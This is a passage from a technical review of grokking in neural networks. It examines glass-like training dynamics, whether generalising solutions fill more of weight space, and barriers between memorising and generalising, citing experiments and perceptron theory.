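This agrees with the account, but fixing the norm differs from slow cooling. Glassy states remain possible for a slowly cooled liquid, which avoids them because it has time to rearrange, whereas fixing the norm removed the network's glass-like states. The comparison also changed the learning rate and weight decay, from 0.003 and 1 in the grokking run on addition to 0.001 and 0 in the fixed-norm runs.

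A later experiment by members of the same group is more direct evidence against cooling speed as the cause. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network at norm 30 with a learning rate of 0.01, more than three times the rate in the grokking run. It reached perfect test accuracy within 120 steps. However, its loss fell only to about 0.14, so arguably it never got cold enough to become a glass. In that case, the norm protects the network by limiting how far the loss can fall, and the speed of the fall matters less.

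*The Grokked Illusion* also shows that a two-dimensional map can leave out large differences between networks' weights. The trained network and a network sampled from the equilibrium curve both had perfect test accuracy and a norm of 30, with similar but not identical losses. Effective rank measures how many independent patterns a weight matrix contains, weighted by their strength. In the matrix that forms the attention queries, it was 2.2 for the trained network and 96.8 for the sampled one, out of a possible 128. A matrix of independent random numbers would have an effective rank of about 103.

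The trained network also lost more test accuracy when the researchers made both networks memorise 500 random new examples alongside the old ones. Its accuracy on addition fell from 100 to about 75 per cent, while the sampled network kept about 95 per cent. So a network can lie close to the equilibrium curve on the map while its weights are far from equilibrium. This undermines the claim that a grokking network finally relaxes to equilibrium, because that claim rests on the network's path meeting the curve.

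### Fast cooling and weak gradients

Zhang and colleagues explain the delay by proposing that the network gets trapped in a poor solution and escapes slowly. It gets trapped because optimisers such as Adam quickly make the training loss of an overparameterised network very low, with too little disturbance to shake the network out. Escape is slow because the gradients are very small when the loss is very low. They add that Adam's rescaling of the gradients can dampen the updates further. In their abstract for a physics conference, they wrote that optimisers cool the weights "too quickly" and trap them in minima that do not generalise.

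The word "minima" fits badly with the absence of barriers. A network in a true minimum of the loss would stay there if it were trained on the full batch without random kicks. The training loss of the grokking networks kept falling throughout, so the weights were on a slope, however gentle. Trapping can then only mean slow movement, and the second step has to explain the whole delay.

Weak gradients would easily explain it under plain gradient descent, where the step is proportional to the gradient. Adam, however, divides the gradient by a running average of its recent size. If every gradient suddenly became a thousand times smaller and stayed there, Adam's steps would at first be a thousand times shorter, then return to their former length as the larger gradients faded from the average. This would take about 14,000 steps with a common default setting, and about 700 with another common setting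 that gives more weight to recent gradients.

Chan and colleagues later confirmed that the weights slow down by orders of magnitude once the network has memorised its examples. But some of this slowing may come from the optimiser's memory rather than from a glass-like landscape. Retraining the network with a different memory length would help to separate the two causes.

The explanation also leaves out weight decay, which acts at full strength however small the gradient is. A memorising network with tiny gradients therefore does not drift freely, because weight decay shrinks its weights and the loss gradient opposes this when the fit to the training data begins to worsen. Zhang and colleagues do name the interaction between glassy dynamics and regularisation as an open question.

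The map's equilibrium also ignores weight decay. The map counts every setting between the walls equally, while the decay pulls weights toward zero. Even with unlimited time, there would be no particular reason to expect training to settle on the map's equilibrium curve. A better reference would count large-norm settings less, in the proportions that the decay implies, although AdamW's decay does not correspond exactly to any single energy.

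A related difficulty is that entropy moves a system only if the system explores at random. A gas fills a room because its molecules move at random and most of their possible arrangements are spread out. A network trained on the full batch follows a single fixed path from its starting weights. A large generalising region makes it more likely that a path ends there, but it doesn't steer a network that isn't exploring at random. The maps do suggest why a noisy method could help. WanD, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea, is covered later with the practical methods.

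### What a map in two coordinates can hide

Each cell of the map adds up all the weight settings with a given loss and accuracy, wherever they lie in weight space. The map therefore shows how many such settings exist but not whether a path connects them. Suppose that a barrier separates a group of settings with accuracies from 0 to 60 per cent from another group with accuracies from 40 to 100 per cent. The combined entropy could rise smoothly from 0 to 100 per cent, yet a network that started in the first group would still get stuck at 60 per cent. Chemists meet the same problem when they plot a reaction along a badly chosen coordinate and the plot fails to show a barrier that the molecule has to cross.

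Zhang and colleagues checked their result by replacing the smoothed accuracy with the loss on the test examples, and again found a single connected high-entropy region and no barrier. This guards against a flaw in the smoothing, but test loss and test accuracy both measure how well the network does on the same examples, so both could miss a barrier in some other coordinate.

The hidden-wall objection is weaker for loss barriers than for entropy barriers. A network that generalised while its training loss fell steadily cannot have crossed a high barrier in that loss. It could still have faced an entropy barrier, meaning a narrow gap it had to find, and the two-dimensional map cannot rule this out. Adding a third coordinate, such as the weight norm or the effective rank, could reveal such a gap, but each added coordinate multiplies the number of cells to sample.

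Glass physicists would also disagree about whether a glass can lack barriers. *Polyamorphism in Glassy Network Materials* (2026) explains that in random first-order theory, a glassy state is stable because a finite free-energy barrier surrounds it. By that standard, a memorising network with no such barrier is not a glass. In other models, motion is slow because only some moves are possible, and the equilibrium entropy has no unusual features. A smooth map is compatible with these models but is not evidence for them.

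### Out of equilibrium, but a glass?

A gap between the path of training and the equilibrium curve shows that the network is out of equilibrium, but not that it is a glass. A cooling cup of coffee is also out of equilibrium. A glass must also have a relaxation time that has grown longer than the experiment, and the thesis *Control and optimisation of irreversible processes in non-equilibrium systems* (2025) calls the glass transition purely kinetic. An entropy map contains no times, so it cannot show whether a network goes through such a transition.

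A test of cooling rate is also missing. Zhang and colleagues used a different learning rate for each rule, but the rules also differ in difficulty, so the experiments do not separate the two effects. Generalisation was slowest for x² + y, which had a higher learning rate than addition and is also harder to learn.

In the permutation task of Power and colleagues, cutting the data made the delay several times longer but hardly changed the speed of fitting. This could fit the glass account if the two training sets are like different liquids, since one liquid can relax far more slowly than another at the same cooling rate. The amount of data would then be the main cause of the delay. One could test the effect of cooling alone by limiting how much the loss may fall in each step while keeping the rule, data, weight norm and weight decay the same. If the glass account is right, a slower descent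 should follow the equilibrium curve more closely and shorten the delay.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic and did not test other tasks known to grok. They suggest using the methods of Kerr Winter and Janssen to check whether a grokking network is a structural glass, so they had not yet established this. Chan and colleagues, from the same group, write that the entropy analysis "does not characterize the dynamics directly" and that the glass account had not been directly validated on training dynamics, a gap their own experiments try to fill.

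### Replies from other groups

In a glass with many separate valleys, independent copies of the system should end up in different arrangements. The maps do not test this, because each shows the training path of a single network. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, made this criticism and attempted the test. They trained 64 networks on addition modulo 113 and compared the final weights of those that shared a training set.

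Such a comparison first has to line up the hidden units, because the same network can be written with them in any order. Their program reordered the weights but not some constant offsets, called biases, so the reordered networks no longer computed the same function. A required check on numerical precision also failed, and the result was inconclusive under the rule they had fixed in advance. The experiment is not evidence for or against the glass account, but the prediction can still be tested.

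*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a phase transition fits the evidence better than "generic slowdown alone". They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo various primes, with 50 starting points for each combination of prime and training fraction, and treated the prime as the size of the system. They measured how far the network's internal signals concentrate in a few patterns. They consider test accuracy a poor measure of the transition because it depends on the output and does not show how the network has reorganised inside. The same criticism applies to the vertical axis of the entropy maps.

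As the prime grew, the change from weak to strong concentration became sharper and settled at a training fraction of about 0.4. The differences between runs at that point kept growing with the prime, whereas they would have levelled off if the change were gradual. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* returns to the idea of barriers and proposes that noise carries the network over them.

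The measurements by Bi and colleagues describe the end of training, whereas the glass account is about how long training takes to get there. A system can have a sharp transition in the amount of data and also relax slowly near it. The statistical comparison favoured a transition over a gradual change, but it did not include a model of slow relaxation. The location of the boundary may also depend on the training limit of 40,000 steps, since networks with slightly too little data might have generalised later. If longer training moved the boundary to smaller training fractions, it would resemble the glass transition temperature, which depends on how long the experimenter waits. If the boundary stayed put, the case for a true transition would be stronger.

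## Do generalising solutions fill more of the weight space than memorising ones?

The glass account works only if the equilibrium state, the one that fills the most weight space at a given training loss, generalises. In the entropy maps, this was true for addition and x² + y but not for x³ + xy² + y. The volume hypothesis is that it is true for neural networks in general.

Stating the hypothesis precisely requires a probability distribution over the weights, called a prior, such as a uniform one between fixed limits. The hypothesis is then that, among networks drawn from the prior that answer every training example correctly, those that generalise fill most of the volume. Some researchers instead use "volume" for the size of the single low-loss basin around one trained network, but many narrow basins can together fill a large volume.

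Most studies test whether the kept networks do as well as networks trained by gradient descent. The glass account only requires them to do better than a network stuck in memorisation.

### Guessing until the network fits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They repeatedly drew all the weights of a small image classifier at random until a network got every training example right. The classifier had over 10,000 weights and sorted images into two classes, with 2 to 32 training images. The training sets were so small because random guessing would get 32 such images right only about once in four billion attempts. The networks found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that networks can generalise without the optimiser's help.

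Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large and produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies its training examples correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy from the large starting weights, against 82.8 per cent for guessing. It averaged 96.3 per cent from standard starting weights.

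They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images. Almost all of these networks then generalised better, ending up about as good as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. Peleg and Hein infer that the best generalising networks fill only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the training images. The guessed networks still did far better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the experiment does not refute the weaker claim that the glass account depends on.

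### Comparing high-entropy states with trained networks

Entropy methods can handle training sets for which guessing would take too long. In the spiral task mentioned earlier, Zhang used 40 training points and networks with 116 to 258 weights. At the training losses that ordinary training reached, the average test accuracy over the available volume of weight space was 83 to 87 per cent, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for the trained networks.

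Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the comparison to four classification and regression tasks. The states with the highest entropy at low training loss generally did better than those SGD reached. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it had faded by a width of 1,000. In a slow molecular-dynamics simulation of a network, test accuracy rose towards 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SGD. Of all these experiments, this simulation comes closest to a direct test of relaxation, because it followed a network moving through weight space.

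### Counting networks with binary weights

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the negative evidence came from very small training sets and the positive evidence from larger ones, so they studied the sizes in between. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings.

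They used three image classifiers:

| Network | Structure | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | One convolutional layer, then 64 hidden units | 75,958 |
| Deeper | A second convolutional layer | 76,282 |
| Wider | 128 hidden units | 151,862 |

Pakman and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, with training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images divided equally among ten classes. For each combination, they estimated the density of states g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that give training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They used the Wang–Landau walk from the previous section, flipping three to nine weights at a time. To save computation, they mapped only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a band ten percentage points wide around the peak. Four or six walkers covered overlapping parts of the band and sometimes swapped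 networks. With 300 or 600 training images, each map took 274 to 645 hours.

Among networks with no training errors, log g falls so steeply on either side of its peak that a randomly chosen network would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. The peak therefore gives the test accuracy that guess-and-check would reach, without the need to run it.

Pakman and colleagues compared these peaks with networks trained by full-batch gradient descent and by SGD, using a method designed for binary weights. The full-batch results for the base network were:

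| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of test errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

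The gap in percentage points was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for every network and both training methods, but in four of the twelve comparisons it grew between 300 and 600 images. For the deeper network on MNIST under full-batch training, the gap fell from 25.7 points at 30 images to 8.3 at 300, then rose to 12.6 at 600.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate. They see this as a way to reconcile the earlier studies. The MNIST evidence looks weaker in the last column of the table. The accuracy gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent, but random sampling's error rate rose relative to gradient descent's as the training set grew. On Fashion-MNIST the gap shrank by both measures. Random sampling did not beat gradient descent in any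 of the eighteen combinations of network, data and training-set size, so these experiments do not reproduce the high-entropy advantage that Yang and colleagues found. Larger training sets might produce it, but 600 images were not enough.

The peak also became sharper with more data, so the networks that fit the training images had more similar test accuracies. A fitting network with unusually high or low test accuracy is rarer with 600 images than with 30.

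Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary networks of this size differ from ordinary ones. The training method may matter too, since SGD did worse than full-batch gradient descent in most cases.

### Why data should favour the rule

Random weights produce simple input–output rules more often than complicated ones, because many weight settings compute the same simple rule, while a complicated rule may need a very particular setting. Pakman and colleagues call this simplicity bias, and regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of it.

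Suppose that randomly drawn weights compute the correct rule with probability p. More training examples do not change p, because the correct rule fits all of them. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases, however, fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The correct rule therefore outweighs all such networks once

(1 − ε)ⁿ < p

With p = 10⁻²⁰ and ε = 0.1, this takes about 440 examples. Networks that perform at chance are easier to eliminate. In the tables modulo 67, they have only the 1-in-10⁴⁰⁹⁸ chance mentioned earlier of fitting the training equations, so the weights that compute the rule could be almost that rare and still fill more of the space than the chance-level networks that fit. The result for x³ + xy² + y would make sense if the weights that compute it are rarer than that, though partly correct networks could also have filled more of the space.

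So the size of the training set can determine which solutions fill most of the weight space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports a similar effect for single basins. The minima that training finds with a small dataset have the largest volume in that dataset's loss landscape, and adding data changes which minima are large. The paper treats the large minima found with little data as counterexamples to the common view that flat minima generalise.

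The argument also holds p fixed, even though p depends on the network and the prior. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to recover an unknown matrix from limited measurements. They proved that guess-and-check falls to the level of chance as the matrices get wider, but improves as more matrices are added.

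Experiments on width gave conflicting results. Wider networks had worse high-entropy states in Zhang's spiral task. Greater width made no clear difference to guessed networks in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and it slightly improved the peak accuracy of nearly all the binary networks. Peleg and Hein also found that depth made guessing worse, although they used at most 32 training images and expect this may change with more data.

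### The choice of measure

To keep the volume finite, Zhang, and later Yang and colleagues, limited every weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of units in a layer. As with the walls in the grokking maps, other limits would give different entropies and might change which kind of solution fills more of the space.

The volume a solution fills also depends on how the network stores its weights. If a weight w can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a solution works whenever w is below 0.1, the solution fills 10 per cent of the range. If the network instead stores u, where w = u³, and u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the same solution works whenever u is below 0.46. It then fills 46 per cent of the range, although the network can compute exactly the same functions as before. If a solution constrains 100 weights in this way, the change multiplies its volume by about 10⁶⁷.

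A further problem in networks of rectified linear units is that loss depends on the scale of the weights. If there are no constant offsets, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number and leaves every answer unchanged. Take a network with three layers of weights that puts the right answer ahead of the wrong one by 1, giving a loss of 0.31. Doubling all the weights increases the lead to 8 and lowers the loss to 0.0003. Two such networks must therefore be put on a common scale before their losses can be compared, and the choice of scale can reverse the result. With the scale that Chiang and colleagues used, guessed networks at a given loss generalised better as they became wider. When Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by its greatest sensitivity to the input, guessed networks generalised worse as they became wider.

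The loss at which networks were compared may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Zhang and Yang and colleagues compared networks at low loss, whereas the guessing experiments and the binary count accepted any network without training errors. When the weights are bounded, a network that fits the training data can reach a very low loss only if its correct answers lead by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights, and Peleg and Hein found that larger margins went with better generalisation. The size of the training set is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang's high-entropy states generalised better with 40 training points, only slightly more than Peleg and Hein's maximum of 32.

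The overall size of the weights matters even more. Scaling a region of d-dimensional space by a factor c in every direction multiplies its volume by c^d. The grokking transformer has about 215,000 weights, so shrinking a region by 4.3 per cent in every direction lowers its entropy by about 9,400. Requiring a network that guesses at random to fit all 2,244 training equations lowers the entropy by about the same amount. A measure that counts all weight values equally between wide limits therefore strongly favours large weights.

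A proper heat bath would settle the choice. If the weights feel a spring of stiffness λ and random kicks at temperature T, their long-run probability is proportional to

exp(−L/T) × exp(−λ|W|²/2T)

where L is the loss and |W| the weight norm. The second factor is a bell-shaped prior in which each weight has variance T/λ. A stronger spring or a colder bath would change the prior, and could change which state has the larger share. Without such a bath, nothing in full-batch training singles out one measure as the right one.

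### What is left of the claim

Relaxation towards equilibrium improves a network only if the typical network at the same loss generalises better than the present one. This condition is easy to meet when the present network has memorised its training data and performs at chance on new data. It held in every experiment with guessed or high-entropy networks described here, including those that count against the volume hypothesis, but the x³ + xy² + y map and the wide-network theorem show that it can fail for a particular task or architecture.

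Relaxation could make a network that already generalises well less accurate. If the base binary network trained on 600 MNIST images wandered at random among all the weight settings that fit those images, its test accuracy would fall from 88.5 per cent to about 75. Relaxation improved generalisation in Yang and colleagues' slow simulation, but on a task where SGD did worse than the high-entropy states.

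Even where the generalising region is larger, a network may reach it for reasons other than its size. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD started from typical fitting networks and moved to better, rarer ones, so the size of a region did not determine where training went. The low effective rank of the trained transformer in *The Grokked Illusion* suggests that it too had reached an unusual part of the generalising region. Gradients and weight decay could have moved it there without any contribution from entropy.

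## Is there a barrier between memorising and generalising?

Zhang and colleagues found no barrier on their entropy maps, but other researchers have calculated or measured barriers in simpler networks. Whether a barrier exists affects how we explain the delay before generalisation. If a network has to cross a barrier, it needs random noise to do so, and the delay should grow exponentially as the noise weakens. If the network is only slow, it can generalise without noise.

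### A perceptron with two-valued weights

The clearest barrier occurs in the perceptron, a single neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. In the teacher–student version, a "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random examples, and the task is to find weights for a "student" perceptron that reproduce the labels. Both have N weights, each either +1 or −1, so there are 2^N possible students, exactly one of which is identical to the teacher.

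The overlap R is the product of the student's weight and the teacher's, averaged over all the weights. It is 1 for a perfect copy and close to 0 for a student picked at random. A student with overlap R has a fraction (1+R)/2 of its weights right, and the number of such students grows with the number of weights N as exp[N H((1+R)/2)], where H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p).

Training eliminates most of them. Each perceptron cuts the space of inputs in half, and the student's cut makes an angle of arccos(R) with the teacher's. The two therefore disagree on a fraction arccos(R)/π of random inputs, and the student gets an example right with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π. With α examples per weight there are αN examples, and the student has to get all of them right. The expected number of students that do so is about exp[N g(R)], where

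g(R) = H((1+R)/2) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)

If g is positive, exponentially many students survive, and if it is negative, usually none do. At R = 1, g is zero because the only student there is the teacher, which always survives.

| Overlap R | Accuracy on new examples | g at α = 1 | g at α = 1.448 | g at α = 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.311 | −0.555 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.157 | −0.025 | −0.168 |
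| 0.7 | 75% | 0.131 | 0.000 | −0.103 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.044 | −0.026 | −0.080 |
| 0.97 | 92% | −0.004 | −0.040 | −0.069 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, about e¹⁵⁷ students near R = 0.5 fit every example but get a third of new ones wrong. They form a peak when the logarithm of the number of students that fit is plotted against R. Adding examples lowers this peak. At α = 1.448, the peak is near R = 0.7 and its height has fallen to zero, the same as the teacher's. Beyond that, only the teacher fits every example, so the accuracy of a student that fits the examples jumps from 75 to 100 per cent.

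No students survive in a gap between the peak and the teacher, and this gap exists even at α = 1. A student with one wrong weight out of 1,000 has its cut tilted by only 0.063 radians, but it still gets 2 per cent of inputs wrong, so its chance of fitting all 1,448 examples is about 10⁻¹³. Weights can change only by a full flip, so no student can approach the teacher gradually while continuing to fit every example.

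### The exact thresholds

The threshold of 1.448 is too high because g describes the average number of surviving wrong students over all possible training sets, and a few unusual sets can dominate an average. If one training set in a million left a billion wrong students and the rest left none, the average would be 1,000 although the typical number is zero. Lyuu and Rivin proved in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that the expected number of wrong students stops growing exponentially at α = 1.44797. The typical number reaches zero at a smaller α.

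Physicists calculate the typical number of students that fit the examples with the replica method, which averages the logarithm of the count instead of the count. In 1990 Géza Györgyi used this method to find a first-order transition to perfect generalisation. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found the same kind of jump in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990). *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the threshold as about 1.245. Exponentially many students fit the examples below this threshold, and only the teacher fits them above it.

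The replica method was not rigorous, but Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved its formula for a broad class of single-layer problems, including this one, in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017). They report the threshold as 1.249, although solving their formula numerically gives 1.245. The simple average therefore overestimates the threshold by about 16 per cent. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby found that averages of this kind approximate the exact theory of the perceptron very well when the student can represent the rule. When it cannot, the approximation generally fails, and there can be true spin-glass phases with many minima separated by high barriers.

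### Why a search can miss the teacher

Just above 1.245 examples per weight, the teacher is the only student that fits every example, but a search may still not find it. The search encounters many students that get a few examples wrong, and these are still concentrated around an intermediate overlap with the teacher.

A student in a heat bath shows how this works. Let the energy be the number of wrong answers, so that a student with E errors has a weight of exp(−E/T) in equilibrium. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* treats the case of very strong noise, which makes the calculation simple. The errors number about αN arccos(R)/π, so the logarithm of the total weight at overlap R, divided by N, is

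G(R) = H((1+R)/2) − a arccos(R)/π, with a = α/T

The teacher becomes the equilibrium state when a exceeds about 1.70, but a separate peak at lower overlap R remains metastable until a reaches about 2.08. At a = 1.9 with 1,000 weights, the teacher is e⁵⁸ times more probable than all the states near R = 0.67 combined. To reach the teacher from there, the student has to pass through overlaps near 0.93, which are about 50 million times less probable than the states near 0.67. With 100 weights, they would be only about six times less probable, and the student would cross them easily.

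The barrier between memorising and generalising in a perceptron grows with the size of the system, because the weights have no neighbours and so no small group of them can settle into the right answer first. The barrier to freezing does not grow in this way, because one small cluster can cross it by itself.

Without noise, the comparable range runs from 1.245 to about 1.493 examples per weight, or from about 12,450 to 14,930 examples for 10,000 weights. Barbier and colleagues call this range a hard phase because the examples determine the answer but approximate message passing, the best efficient method known, fails to find it. This method repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. The formula that gives the threshold also predicts when the method succeeds in very large problems. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that does better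 and tend to think that none exists, but this remains unproved. They also mention an earlier argument that metastable states persist to at least 1.628 examples per weight, which might trap a search by random moves even where message passing works.

Practical methods have trouble over a wider range. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that solve the problem, at least outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. In the lower part of this window, below 1.245, exponentially many students fit the examples, but an algorithm may not find one.

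*Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) reports the same jump and a hard phase with three classes and two-valued weights, at roughly twice as many examples per input as with two classes. With continuous weights, as in ordinary networks, the jump can disappear. Barbier and colleagues studied a perceptron in which some weights are zero and the others are continuous. Its error falls smoothly as examples accumulate, and message passing reaches the best possible error throughout. The difficulty remains, however, if the teacher reveals only the size of its weighted sum and not the sign. Slightly more than one example per weight is then enough in principle to recover the weights, but message passing needs 1.128.

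A barrier can explain grokking only if memorisation is metastable, and in large perceptrons with two-valued weights it never is. Above 1.245 examples per weight, a student that fits every example generalises perfectly, so a student trapped in the hard phase must still be making mistakes on its training examples. Below 1.245, some students fit every example and still generalise poorly, but they are the equilibrium state, so waiting longer would not help. The perceptron therefore shows that learning can involve a barrier, but that barrier lies between partial and complete learning, not between memorisation and generalisation.

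### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, found barriers in networks with a hidden layer and continuous weights. They trained the networks to equilibrium with weight decay and Langevin noise, so the noise strength σ² acts as a proper temperature. They varied the noise, the number of examples and the network width, and treated grokking as a change in the equilibrium state rather than an event in time.

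In Rubin and colleagues' first task, the answer depends on a single hidden direction in the input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The network had 150 inputs and 700 hidden units, and was trained on 3,000 examples. They tracked how closely each hidden unit's weights line up with the hidden direction, and showed that the probability of an alignment Φ has the form exp[−d S(Φ)], where d is the number of inputs and S does not grow with d. Any bump in S between two minima therefore becomes a barrier that grows with d, as in the perceptron.

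Their control parameter combines the settings of the experiment:

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴ d N)

Here n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden units and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. For small u, the function S has one minimum, at zero alignment, so the units do not align with the hidden direction. At u ≈ 30.2, two other minima near +1 and −1 become as deep as the one at zero. With the settings above, this corresponds to a noise level of σ² = 0.18. In simulations of 200 networks, the networks started to learn the cubic part at about that level.

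The units do not all switch at once. Rubin and colleagues compare this with compressing water vapour. As droplets form, the pressure on the remaining vapour drops, so droplets and vapour coexist over a range of volumes. In the network, the remaining error corresponds to the pressure. Once some units have aligned with the hidden direction, the error is smaller, so the other units are pushed less strongly to align. The aligned units are like the droplets, although they do not cluster in space.

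The transition also reduced the data needed. They estimate that an infinitely wide network would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, but their own network began to learn it with 3,000. They suggest that the units first find the direction from the easy linear part and then reuse it for the cubic part.

Their second task was modular addition with a prime of 401, for which they solved the theory's equations numerically for a network of 1,000 hidden units that square their input. As σ² falls to 0.227, minima that encode the addition rule become as deep as the minimum at zero, and below 0.175 the minimum at zero no longer matters. Across this range, the network's output error falls by about 30 per cent, which they describe as a manifestation of grokking. This change is much smaller than the jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy in the experiments of Power and colleagues,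 although accuracy can change more than output error does.

The theory only partly explains delayed generalisation. To make it solvable, Rubin and colleagues replaced sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, and for modular addition they used every pair of numbers. With no held-out data, the calculation cannot distinguish memorisation from generalisation. They acknowledge that the approximation removes the generalisation gap, and report further simulations on limited data in which the gap appears together with the same changes in the units. For modular addition they also added an unusual sixth-power penalty on the weights to keep the equations simple. They did not calculate how long a network would take to cross the barrier, so it is plausible but not shown that the first-order transition causes a long delay.

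*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) treats training as Brownian motion along a reaction coordinate, the term in chemistry for the path a molecule follows as it changes from one form to another. In this model, the delay between memorising and generalising is the time needed to cross a free-energy barrier, and it falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. This agrees with the results of Power and colleagues on a permutation task, where each percentage point of the operation table removed from training lengthened the delay by a similar factor. But those measurements cover only five percentage points, too short a range to distinguish an exponential from many other steep curves.

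### Noise-driven escape in a linear network

Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times directly in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. Their linear network multiplies its input by three weight matrices in a row and applies no other operation. It has 170 weights and learns two patterns linking inputs to outputs, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8.

The barrier comes from the penalty on large weights. If the network reproduces a pattern with strength λ, and its three layers share the work equally, each contributes λ^(1/3). The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squares of these contributions. For a pattern of true strength s and a penalty of strength β, the loss is

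½(λ − s)² + (3β/2) λ^(2/3)

When λ is small, λ^(2/3) is much larger than λ, so the first step towards learning the pattern costs more than it gains. For s = 0.8 and β = 0.32, the formula gives:

| Learned strength λ | Misfit | Penalty | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 0.09 (top of the barrier) | 0.252 | 0.096 | 0.348 |
| 0.34 (second minimum) | 0.106 | 0.234 | 0.340 |
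| 0.8 | 0 | 0.414 | 0.414 |

With only two layers of weights, the penalty grows in proportion to λ and there is no barrier.

Ersoy and Wiesner first trained the network with a penalty of 0.361, strong enough to make it lose the weaker pattern. They then lowered the penalty to 0.32 and continued training. The network went about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training examples) without the weaker pattern, then learned it abruptly. A network started from random weights at the same penalty took about 10 epochs to learn it. When the network started with neither pattern, it learned them one at a time and needed more than 10,000 epochs in all.

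The experiments therefore show that a trapped network can take hundreds of times longer to learn, but the researchers set the trap on purpose, and this network did not get trapped when it started from ordinary random weights. In the grokking experiments, ordinary training leads to memorisation, and how training would get the network into such a trap remains unexplained.

To check that noise drives the escape, they varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005 with a fixed batch size. If the effective temperature is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size B, the Arrhenius law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises linearly with B/η. A straight line fitted their five points, each an average of 50 runs, with an R² of 0.991. This supports the law, but the same five rates would still give an R² of about 0.91 if there were no barrier and the escape time were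 simply inversely proportional to the learning rate.

The height of the barrier is less clear. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner put the lowest route out of the trap at only 0.003. They attribute the difference to the other 169 directions in weight space. In their formula, however, this contribution is proportional to the temperature, so dividing it by the temperature, as the Arrhenius law requires, leaves a constant that moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Part of the difference may come from their temperature scale, which they took from the total variance of the gradient over all directions, because the noise along the escape route could be much weaker.

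The figure of 0.003 is doubtful, since the table above gives a barrier of about 0.03. The table also shows a lower loss for the trapped state, which lacks the weaker pattern, although the paper treats the state with both patterns as more stable. By the formula, the two states have equal loss at β = 0.295, and the trapped state has the lower loss at 0.32. The experiment may scale the penalty slightly differently from the formula, since the measured transitions also came at slightly higher penalties than predicted (0.36 and 0.42 against 0.351 and 0.411). Until this is settled, the delay in escaping is better established than the explanation of how long it lasts.

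Another run reproduced a grokking curve, with a training set of 25 examples and a much weaker penalty of 0.0025. The researchers again started the network in the trap. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But the batch size was 64, larger than the training set, so there was no batch noise to cause an escape unless they drew examples with repetition. The formula also gives a barrier of only about 10⁻⁸ at this penalty. A slow start from nearly zero weights might explain this plateau better than a barrier.

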